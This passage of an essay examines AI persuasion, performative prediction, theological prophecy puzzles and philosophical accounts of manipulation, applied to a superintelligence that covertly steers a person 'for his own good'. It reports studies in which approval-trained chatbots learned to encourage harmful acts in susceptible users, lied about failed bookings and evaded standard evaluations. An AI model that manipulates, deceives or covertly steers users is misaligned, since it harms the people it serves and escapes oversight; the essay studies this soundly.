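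These results fit the formula for the gain from personalisation. If presenting many relevant-sounding facts works best on nearly everybody, there is little to gain from treating people differently. But the 0.43 points measure only what background information adds. Every model could already adapt to what the person said during the conversation, and conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering the person's particular doubts, and some from having more time to present facts. The models also lacked the years of records about someone's purchases, messages and moods that a large company might have.

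The effects can be large even without much personalisation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters who chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued for, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

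The models' advantage came mostly from speed and volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and typing speed. Under those limits, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

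The models could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to a model raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to a model about the charity were no longer detectably more generous when they received another £1 after about four and a half months. An arranger who wanted to change somebody's outlook permanently would therefore have to keep talking to them, and it is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations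 accumulate. The fading does not matter to an arranger who needs only one act, because they can hold the conversation just beforehand.

All these people had agreed to take part in paid studies and spent about ten minutes on each conversation. Outside a study, many would ignore the chatbot or leave. The shifts are also averages over large groups, so they do not show that a model could reliably change the mind of a particular person chosen in advance.

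### Targeting that nobody asked for

The experiments with background information tested personalisation that researchers deliberately built in. Personalisation can also arise unintentionally, from what a system is rewarded for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get approval from users, as a company might do with the thumbs-up button in a chatbot. The users were played by another language model.

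In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most users approved of sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The chatbot also saw a short description of each user, which hinted that the gameable ones were gullible or depended on it too much. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say the gameable users were gullible, as long as something set them apart.

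This is the contextual bandit again, with the user's description as the context, the reply as the option and approval as the reward. If the chatbot had encouraged everyone, it would have lost the approval of 98% of users. Giving everyone sound advice would have lost the approval of the other 2%, so the chatbot could get the most approval only by treating the two groups differently.

Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find two with gameable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

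Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training, but this made little difference to the chatbot's behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data. This often helped, but in one setting it replaced one harmful behaviour with another. When the system for booking tickets failed, the chatbot had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

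These experiments used simulated users, so they show that training for approval can produce targeting when susceptible people exist and the system can recognise them, but not how many real people are susceptible or how far a chatbot could lead them. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Models trained this way usually have no information about the person rating them, so they can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A chatbot that keeps information about its users can also learn what works on each of them.

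## Predictions that change what they predict

A chatbot that has learned what works on each user need not reveal its predictions. When a forecaster publishes a prediction, however, people can react in ways that make it false. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes economic forecasting hopeless, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Forecasts can also cause the outcomes they predict. If a bank charges a customer more interest because it predicts she will probably default, the extra cost may cause her to default. Researchers in machine learning call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

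### Forecasts that survive being published

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a published forecast can be right even if people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument. The forecast is *p*, and the outcome once people have heard it is R(*p*), both between 0 and 1. The forecast is right if R(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of R. The graph of R crosses a square from the left side to the right. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the graph must meet the diagonal on which outcome and forecast are equal, so at least one forecast is accurate.

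Suppose the tax app publishes a forecast of the share of its users who will report their extra income this year. People are readier to report it if they expect others to, and the outcome is

R(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

The only accurate forecast is 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. An app can approach this forecast without the formula by announcing each year the share of users who reported the income the year before. If it first announces 30%, 45% of users report the income. Announcing 45% the next year produces 52.5%, and announcing 52.5% the year after produces 56.25%. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 60%.

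Revising a forecast to match the last outcome does not always make it accurate. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when they expect others to use it, so that announcing a forecast *p* produces the outcome R(*p*) = 1 − *p*. The accurate forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who announces 0.3 sees 0.7, then announces 0.7 and sees 0.3, and so on forever.

The tax app could also give up accuracy to get more people to report their income. If it announces that everyone will report, 80% do. That forecast is 20 points too high, but more people report than after the accurate forecast.

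Sometimes more than one forecast is accurate. Suppose that users tend to do what they think the majority will do, so that they react most strongly to forecasts near the middle. Let R(*p*) be 0.1 + 0.5*p* for forecasts up to 0.4, 2*p* − 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.4 + 0.5*p* above that:

| Forecast | Share who report the income |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 |
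| 0.8 | 0.8 |

The forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are all accurate, but 0.5 is unstable. If the app announces 0.45 instead, repeated corrections move the forecast to 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and towards 0.2. If it announces 0.55, they move it to 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and towards 0.8. So an operator who publishes only accurate forecasts can still choose whether a fifth or four fifths of the users report their income. Anyone who checked the app's record afterwards would find no errors in either case. The operator's choice resembles the one Molina's God makes among feasible worlds.

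### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning in 2020. Instead of one published number, they considered a model that makes a separate prediction about each person. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. In their framework the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results from using it. The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

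PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; *z*)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data it produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to replace it.

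The first version of the tax app shows the difference. Suppose each user who reports the income counts as 1 and each who doesn't counts as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between this number and the forecast. When the app announces 0.6, 60% of users report and the average loss is 0.24. When it announces 1, 80% report and the average loss is 0.2, even though the forecast is further from the overall share. In general, the average loss when the app announces *p* is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so 1 is the optimal forecast. But 1 is not stable, because 0.8 would have been a better forecast on the data it produces, and further corrections lead back to 0.6.

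Announcing 1 has the lower loss because users are easier to predict individually when 80% of them act alike than when 60% do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk: learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which changes the data into something easier to fit. If people kept behaving as they do under the forecast of 0.6, announcing 1 would have a loss of 0.4, so an app that could only learn would not announce 1. But the announcement changes people's behaviour, which cuts the loss to 0.2.

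Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining, the machine-learning version of correction, must settle down. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and β how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. If

ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the tax app ε is 0.5, and γ equals β for squared error, so the distance halves each time. For the road ε is 1, the condition fails, and the forecasts alternate. When users follow the majority, ε is 2 in the middle of the range, and the result of retraining depends on where it starts. The theorem guarantees only that retraining stops somewhere stable, which may be far from the best model.

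### How much a forecaster can steer

A small website and a dominant search engine could make the same prediction with very different effects. In 2022 Hardt and other colleagues defined performative power to measure this:

P = sup over *f* of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here U is the set of users, *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the same user would do if the firm made the change *f*. For each possible change, the formula averages the difference it would make across users, then takes the largest of these averages. If the tax app now announces 0.6 and could announce any figure, its biggest effect would come from announcing 0, which lowers the share who report from 60% to 30%. If nobody reacts in the opposite direction, the app's performative power is 0.3. The formula measures only the size of the effect, so a firm that could do harm scores as high as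 one that could do an equally large amount of good.

In a simple economic model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopolist has the most performative power and that personalising predictions increases it. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, neither has performative power, because users can switch.

Mendler-Dünner and others tried to measure this power in 2024 with a browser extension that rearranged people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down the page could change its traffic by as much as 66%. They then roughly estimated how much of a price-comparison site's traffic Google could influence. They assumed that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect in those two positions is 20% smaller than the 66% measured for the top result. That gives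 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%.

Only the 66% comes from the experiment. The first assumption has some support, since the European Commission reported that up to 82% of such sites' traffic in Europe came through Google in 2012, but the 30% is only an illustration. The figure also concerns clicks, which people can redirect with almost no effort, so a firm that can move a third of a site's visitors may have little power over whether Anna lies to an inquiry.

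### Perfectly calibrated and uninformative

The 1954 argument requires reactions to change continuously with the forecast, but real reactions can jump. School counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to a student. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can cope with any reaction, however abrupt, as long as the predictions affect only the outcomes and the forecaster may choose at random between forecasts.

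His method is designed for the worst case, in which an opponent sees each forecast before deciding the outcome. The program records its past errors and picks each new forecast so that its errors on similar cases balance out. The resulting predictions are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They can also be calibrated within each group on a chosen list, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of cases, *n*, grows.

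But calibrated forecasts can be useless. In Perdomo's example, R(*p*) is *p* + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and *p* − 0.01 above that. No single forecast is accurate, because the event's probability always differs from the forecast by 0.01. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and slightly more than 0.5 the rest. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and just over 49% after the second, so the errors cancel, and a calibration check that groups nearly identical forecasts shows almost no error. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Every case is close to a coin toss, and the average squared error is about 0.25, practically the worst possible here. If the forecaster had always announced 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

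Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster must steer outcomes as well as match them. That is a fair criticism of calibration as a standard, but accuracy is not a sufficient standard for steering either. In his example, always announcing 1 makes the event happen 99% of the time and has the same error, 0.01, as the other forecast. If the event is leaving school early, one of these equally accurate forecasts leads to nearly everyone staying in school and the other leads to nearly everyone leaving. Perdomo says that the choice of loss function has to reflect wider goals than accuracy.

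### Systems that gain from making people predictable

Suppose Ben watches news on half his evenings and music on the other half, and nothing in his records shows which it will be. The best possible predictor is right half the time. If a system's recommendations get him to watch music nine evenings out of ten, the system can predict music every evening and be right 90% of the time, without having learned anything more about him.

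Whether a system has an incentive to do this depends on how its designers train it. A model fit once to old records has no such incentive, because it can only learn from them. A program running the bandit loop may change what Ben will want tomorrow by accident, but it gets no reward today for doing so, whereas a program that plans many evenings ahead does. A company can also select for steering even if none of its programs plan ahead. Some methods for reducing performative risk make small changes to a model, deploy each version, and keep the ones that lower the loss. These methods will keep a version that makes people more predictable as readily as one that models them more accurately, even if nobody at the company intended it.

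Even when nobody is trying to steer people, someone who compares predictive models by their accuracy could prefer one that does harm. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct, and retraining on the result makes the model overestimate the risk for similar patients. The other predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff follow up after discharge and the patient stays well. That prediction counts as an error, and retraining makes the model underestimate the risk for patients who get no follow-up.

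One remedy is to measure how predictions affect outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this requires a company to record at least its predictions and people's characteristics and outcomes, but that these records are not always enough. If a bank's risk score is fully determined by a customer's income and history, customers with the same record all get the same score, so the bank can't compare them with similar people who got a different one. Adding a little randomness to the scores solves this. Sometimes sorting people into a few categories is enough, because customers on either side of a boundary are almost alike but receive different predictions.

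Another remedy is to score a model only on a group of people for whom nobody acts on its predictions. Steering everyone else would then not improve its score. But Fybish and Susnjak point out an ethical problem with this, since some patients would go without care the model recommends.

They also report a disagreement about what forecasters should aim for. On what Khosrowi calls the mitigation view, forecasters should work out how people will react to a forecast and correct for it. On the appraisal view, forecasters may welcome their influence if it does good. Khosrowi rejects both, because mitigation can throw away real benefits and appraisal can let the forecaster's values undermine the model's credibility. Mitigation has a further problem with the majority-following users. Correcting for their reaction leaves the app with more than one accurate forecast, and whichever it publishes will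 determine how many people report their income.

The people whom a model predicts can also steer it. In 2023 Hardt and others studied groups who agree to put the same hidden mark in their data, such as a watermark in the videos they upload, and to pair it with the label they want the model to give. If a fraction α of users take part and the mark turns up in a fraction ξ of ordinary data, the chance that the model responds to the mark as they want is at least

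1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

If 1% of users take part and the mark appears in one ordinary item in a thousand, the figure is about 90%. This assumes that the firm's model fits its data perfectly, but weaker versions of the result don't need that assumption.

### Telling Peter what he will do

When Jesus tells Peter that he will deny him, the prediction becomes part of Peter's circumstances, so God has to know what Peter would do after hearing it. Pruss (2007), in *Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge*, explains why simple foreknowledge does not seem to be enough. Peter's denial would explain God's belief that he will deny Jesus, that belief would explain why God tells him, and being told would help explain what Peter does, so the explanation would be circular. Middle knowledge seems to avoid this, because God would know before deciding anything that Peter would deny Jesus if told.

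Flint saw a difficulty here. God cannot lie or be mistaken, so it is necessarily true that if God tells Peter he will deny Jesus, he will, and that if God tells Peter he will stay loyal, he will. Every prophecy is then a fixed point, so requiring a prophecy to come true does not help God choose one. Pruss compares this to St Paul wondering whether to forbid divorce. Paul may know that anything he writes under divine inspiration is true, but he can't work out from this what to write.

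*Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions* (Oppy and Saward, 2014) turns this difficulty into an objection. If God can prophesy free acts, God could prophesy that every person will freely do right in every choice. Everyone would then freely do right, whatever the other counterfactuals of freedom were, and Plantinga could no longer say that such a world might not have been feasible. A Molinist might reply that people would not be free if God had prophesied everything they do. Oppy and Saward answer with a story in which God creates an angel, tells it all of future history, and destroys it before creating anything else. If people would have been free had the angel never existed, it is hard to see why they would not be free when it had existed and been destroyed before them.

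The answer is convincing, and the angel case also shows a weakness in the objection. Nobody in the later world hears what God told the angel, so the prophecy can't influence anyone. It would be very strange if God could make Anna honest by telling an angel that she would be. It is more natural to think that God could truthfully say this only if Anna *would* be honest. It is necessarily true that whatever God prophesies will happen, but it doesn't follow that God can make just any prophecy.

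Oppy and Saward insist that a complete description of the circumstances must include God's prophecy, and on Flint's definition it does. So a Molinist needs a narrower description, covering the words Anna hears but not the fact that the speaker cannot be wrong. Cohen's example of Roy in the restaurant called for similar care. On the narrower description, what Anna would do is contingent, and there are four possibilities:

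| If she heard that she would lie, Anna would | If she heard that she would tell the truth, Anna would | What God could truthfully tell her |
|---|---|---|
| lie | tell the truth | Either |
| lie | lie | Only that she will lie |
| tell the truth | tell the truth | Only that she will tell the truth |
| tell the truth | lie | Neither |

If Anna does whatever she hears she will do, God can choose between two true prophecies, like the app with two stable forecasts. God can then make her honest by telling her that she will be. If she does the opposite of whatever she hears, God knows how she would respond to each prophecy but can't truthfully make either. Perdomo's forecaster could avoid this problem by randomizing its forecasts, but only because a calibrated forecaster can get individual forecasts wrong.

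This reply still has a gap, because God needs to know what Anna or Peter would do on hearing the words *from God*, and the narrower description leaves that out. Flint suggested that God could consider all the other ways Peter might come to believe that God had told him this, such as a hallucination or a misheard remark. If Peter would deny Jesus in every one of them, God can make the prophecy. Pruss objects that if these cases agree only by coincidence, the real prophecy might still be the exception. He proposes a necessary principle instead: a difference in circumstances can't change what people would freely do if it doesn't affect their conscious or unconscious minds. For instance, if Bob drinks coffee in his enemy's house, we assume he would also have drunk it if it had contained a poison he couldn't detect. The principle resembles Bergmann's about the specks of dust and faces the same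 difficulty.

Pruss thinks that a God with only foreknowledge could use the principle too. God could decide that Peter will seem to hear the prediction, either in a hallucination or because God really speaks, then foresee that Peter denies Jesus, and only then decide to speak. Corabi and Germino (2013), in *Prophecy, Foreknowledge, and Middle Knowledge*, reply that God can't foresee Peter in that state unless something in particular has caused it. If it was a hallucination, God did not speak, and if God spoke, God did so before knowing what Peter would do. This seems right, and it gives Molinists an advantage over defenders of simple foreknowledge, provided that there are true counterfactuals of freedom. Byerly (2010), in *Ockhamism vs Molinism, round 2*, defends Molinists against followers of Ockham. Ted Warfield had argued that if the two groups answer the problem of prophecy differently,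 the Molinists are in trouble. Byerly argues that the followers of Ockham may be the ones in trouble instead.

Corabi and Germino also notice that in Matthew, Mark and Luke, Peter remembers the prediction only after the cock crows. If he had forgotten it when he denied Jesus, hearing it may have had little effect on what he did.

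## When steering by arrangement wrongs the person steered

If someone makes Anna honest by telling her that she will be honest, she may remain free and end up better off, but she may still object to his method. She would probably say that he manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and an arranger who tells no lies and makes no threats counts as a manipulator on some of their accounts but not on others.

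Some philosophers doubt that arranging a situation is manipulation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells Joel Rudinow's case of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules force her to do what the officer asks. The man deceives the officer but only puts the psychiatrist in a position where she has to act against her own judgement. Claudia Mills would call only the deception manipulation, because she keeps the word for changes to what goes on inside a person. But Shakespeare's Iago changes what Othello believes by leaving a handkerchief where it will make him suspicious. An arranger can tamper with someone's mind through their surroundings, so the arrangement's effect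 on the person's thinking matters more than whether the arranger worked through circumstances.

### Five accounts of the wrong

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason doesn't fit guilt trips or nagging, whose victims usually think a lot about what they are being pressed to do. It better fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes people buy a drink without thinking. Stretching the idea to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, since even dressing up for a job interview would count as manipulation. Massimo Renzo therefore says that a manipulator exploits the victim's reasoning instead of bypassing it, by deliberately interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons. This version is more useful for judging arrangers, because they usually need people's reasoning to carry out the plan.

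Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with a case that this account handles well, in which Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless".

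The account does worse with an example of Anne Barnhill's, which Klenk (2021) uses against it in *(Online) manipulation*. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, yet he seems to manipulate her. Klenk also objects that, on this account, a salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being a manipulator as soon as the buyer saw through him. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, just as a lie that nobody believes deceives nobody. They can't say this about Janice's father, because he succeeded.

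Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago is a clear case, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The account is harder to apply to a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent who gives in may believe nothing false, feel nothing inappropriate and just want some peace. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential one but argues that it fails. In 2025 Noggle widened it to cover any mistake that the influencer induces, including giving in against one's better judgement, so it covers the parent only if she thought she should refuse.

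Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. Janice's father manipulates her if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her why the trip was dangerous. The account also covers machines, even if they have no hidden motives. A program that keeps whichever notifications and screen layouts sell the most may end up with tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that a program without intentions can manipulate only in a loose sense, but on Klenk's account what matters is its indifference to whether its methods show people their reasons. The awkward cases are parents of small children, who often use whatever works because the children don't yet grasp reasons. Klenk accepts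 that these parents manipulate and suspects that it is often permissible, so we need more than his account to decide when manipulation is wrong.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit focuses on power instead of influence. He holds that one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer to them. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still at the master's mercy. The accounts of manipulation don't cover this master, because he isn't influencing anybody. Pettit's idea is less useful for explaining how a stranger wrongs a tourist by tricking her out of twenty pounds and disappearing, because the stranger has hardly any power over her life.

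### A superintelligence that means well

None of these accounts was made for the following case, so the verdicts on it are extensions of them. A superintelligence wants Ben to save for his old age, purely for his own good, and it might go about this in four ways:

1. It advises him openly to save a tenth of his pay, explains why, and answers his questions honestly.
2. It sets up a default. A tenth of his pay goes into a pension unless he ticks a box, and a notice tells him this and gives the reason.
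3. It knows that he will ignore a certain article about poverty in old age unless he reads it just after visiting his hard-up uncle. The article is accurate. The machine puts it at the top of his news that evening and doesn't tell him why.
4. Over thirty years it arranges whom he meets, so that his flatmates, colleagues and eventually his wife are people whose example will make him thrifty. They all like him sincerely and know nothing of the plan.

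| Does it manipulate or dominate Ben? | Open advice | Visible default | Secretly timed article | Arranged company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Only if he never thinks about it | Only if his mood replaces thought | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty attitudes | No | No | Only if his fear is excessive | Only if his friends mislead him |
| Carelessness about his reasons | No | Yes, if the machine would rely on inertia anyway | Depends on why it chose that evening | Depends on why it chose those people |
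| Domination | Yes, if nobody can check its power | Same | Same | Same |

On Klenk's account, whether the machine manipulates Ben depends on why it picked the evening of the visit. If it picked that evening because seeing his uncle helps Ben understand what poverty in old age is like, it does what a good teacher does when she waits until a pupil is ready. But if it would just as readily have used an evening when Ben was too tired to argue, it manipulates him, even though he reads the same article on the same evening. The same distinction applies to Suárez's example of asking Peter at the right moment.

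The arranged company involves far more control than one well-timed article, but most of the accounts provide no further objection to it. Ben's friends give him good reasons, and he thinks about them. On the hidden-influence view, the secrecy is objectionable, but that objection would disappear if the machine told Ben at twenty that it would choose his company for life, and he would probably be more upset than before. Renzo's version provides a stronger objection if the machine has kept Ben away from everyone who could have made a good case for spending the money while he was young, because the machine has then interfered with his efforts to weigh his reasons, even if everything he heard was true.

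Domination explains why telling Ben about the arrangement would not be enough, because he would still be unable to do anything about it. But on Pettit's account, Ben is also dominated when the machine advises him openly. In that case he has no complaint about the advice itself, only about having to live under something with the power to do much more to him. A machine could influence Ben in an unobjectionable way and still wrong him by having that power, so describing what is wrong here takes one account of how the machine influences him and another of the power it holds over him.

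Current methods forecast people's lives so poorly that it is doubtful any machine could manage the thirty-year plan. The first three don't require such forecasting.

### Whether anyone can avoid steering

Defenders of nudges often say that no setting is neutral. A surgeon explaining the risk of an operation can cite a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear about survival. Since she is bound to influence them somehow, the defenders see nothing manipulative in choosing the wording deliberately.

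The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into people. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Bumping the rival was inevitable, but that does not excuse bumping him *out of the train*. Similarly, the surgeon has to choose some order, but her aim in choosing it need not be to get a signature.

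An accurate predictor seems to have a better defence than the surgeon. It could argue as follows:

1. The machine knows what Ben will do under each option open to it, including doing nothing.
2. It has to take one of these options.
3. So it has to choose what Ben will do.

If the argument works, a machine that leaves the article at the bottom of the page has chosen for Ben to be poor, just as it would have chosen the opposite by moving the article up. Molina's God is in the same position, since any world God creates contains choices God foresaw.

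The conclusion is true in only one sense. Choosing an option whose result you know is different from choosing it *because* of that result. A doctor may mention a risk because patients are entitled to know, even though she knows her patient will then refuse the operation, and nobody would say that she steered the patient into refusing. As with Anna's hearing, engineers can check whether the machine places an article because of the predicted result by changing the prediction and seeing whether the article moves. It would not move if the machine sorted the news by date, or by what Ben has said he wants to read.

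A good enough predictor, however, can also predict what Ben will do under each of these rules. If it sorts by date because that puts the article where he will see it, it is steering him again, this time through its choice of rule. It can avoid this by letting someone else, most obviously Ben, choose the rule. It can also avoid it by not working out what Ben would do, an option Molina's God lacks because an omniscient being can't help knowing.

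There are limits to how far a machine should ignore its predictions about people. If it has already predicted that Ben will step in front of a bus unless his phone rings, it should make the phone ring. A predictor is responsible for what it foresees and allows, as well as for what it does. That gives it a reason to help people when a lot is at stake, but no general permission to get them to do what it thinks best.

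### When the person is better off

The pension Ben ends up with doesn't seem to remove the objection to steering him either. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms its victims, manipulating people for their own good wouldn't be even slightly wrong, and most people don't believe that. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may well be right to do it, but another way would have been better, which suggests that manipulating her counted against his plan even though she benefited.

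Sarah Buss is less troubled by such cases. She argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Her argument is a fair warning against treating all charm as an offence, but it applies poorly to the superintelligence. People in love can usually charm each other back, and either can leave, whereas Ben can't arrange the machine's circumstances.

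Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a well-meaning artificial intelligence that places the human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to. People hand over one decision after another because the machine decides better, and they gradually lose the skill of deciding. Krook thinks no reward could make up for this loss. Slave owners in the American South said their slaves were happy, and nobody now thinks this justified slavery.

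The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Krook adds that captives are never *truly* happy and quotes Frederick Douglass, a former slave, on how slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. If that is the answer to the slave owners, it shows only that they were wrong about the facts. It doesn't address people who really are content under a kind machine. Pettit can answer that they are still at its mercy. Even so, "no reward" is too strong, because people often accept some loss of control for safety or health. A sensible objection to the machine would concern how much control it takes and whether people can get it back.

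Bergmann's appeal to a creator's rights is no help to the superintelligence, which did not make Ben.

### What Ben would agree to

Hypothetical consent is most persuasive when asking is impossible, as when a surgeon treats an unconscious patient. A machine can usually ask the person it steers, and the one that timed the article could have messaged Ben at any point, so the claim that he would consent if asked is a weaker defense. Asking would sometimes spoil the effect of secret timing, but that is a poor excuse for hiding a default, since research suggests that people respond to nudges about as strongly when they know about them.

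Asking Ben for consent also lets him refuse, set conditions, or change his mind next year. He can do none of these things if the machine only predicts that he would say yes, even if the prediction is perfectly accurate.

Actual consent is a much better defence. Suppose Ben asks the machine to hide betting advertisements from him and to ring his sister if he starts gambling. The machine then steers him by arranging his circumstances, sometimes without his noticing, but he has no grounds for complaint. His agreement justifies the steering only if he understands roughly what he is agreeing to, he can withdraw his agreement, and the machine did not arrange for him to give it. A machine that can predict that Ben will say yes on Friday evening and no on Monday morning can get his agreement by asking on Friday. Anyone checking his consent would therefore have to know how the machine chose when to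 ask.

Later approval has the same weakness, only worse. At sixty, Ben may be sincerely grateful for the companions the machine chose for him. But he is judging those companions by values he learned from them. If the machine had surrounded him with spendthrifts, he might have been just as grateful for a life of spending freely.

And Ben can consent only for himself. To arrange whom he meets, the machine also has to arrange the lives of his flatmates, his colleagues and his wife. It steered them to a certain city or job so that Ben would save money, and nobody asked for their consent. Planning whom one person meets over thirty years means steering many other people, some of whom may gain nothing from it.

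### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only when the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also requires that the technique lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

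The definition combines parts of several of the philosophers' accounts and also requires harm, which none of those accounts does. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. Under the guidelines, the ban can also cover a system that nobody meant to be manipulative, for example one that picked up manipulative techniques in training. That would matter for a chatbot like the one that learned to encourage a few susceptible users because they rewarded it with approval.

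A benevolent superintelligence would mostly fall outside the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. The article about old age is accurate and does Ben good, so its secret timing doesn't meet the requirement of harm, and neither do the thirty years of thrifty friends. That requirement is defensible in a law that carries heavy fines, because a ban on all hidden influence would cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. But it leaves people with little protection from someone who runs their lives well.

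The requirement that the person would not otherwise have taken the decision depends on a counterfactual of freedom, as the American test for entrapment does. Experiments give regulators better evidence about groups than about individuals. The Act also protects groups, which should make it easier to rely on such evidence.

### What the developers tell their models

The companies that build the most capable systems have gone further in their written policies. In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) bars anyone from using them for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The company revised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

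Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage relevant to hypothetical consent. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or time to reflect, and it may raise these points, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. According to the document, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. By this standard, the open advice is acceptable, but the secretly timed article is not if the machine's only justification is that Ben would thank it later.

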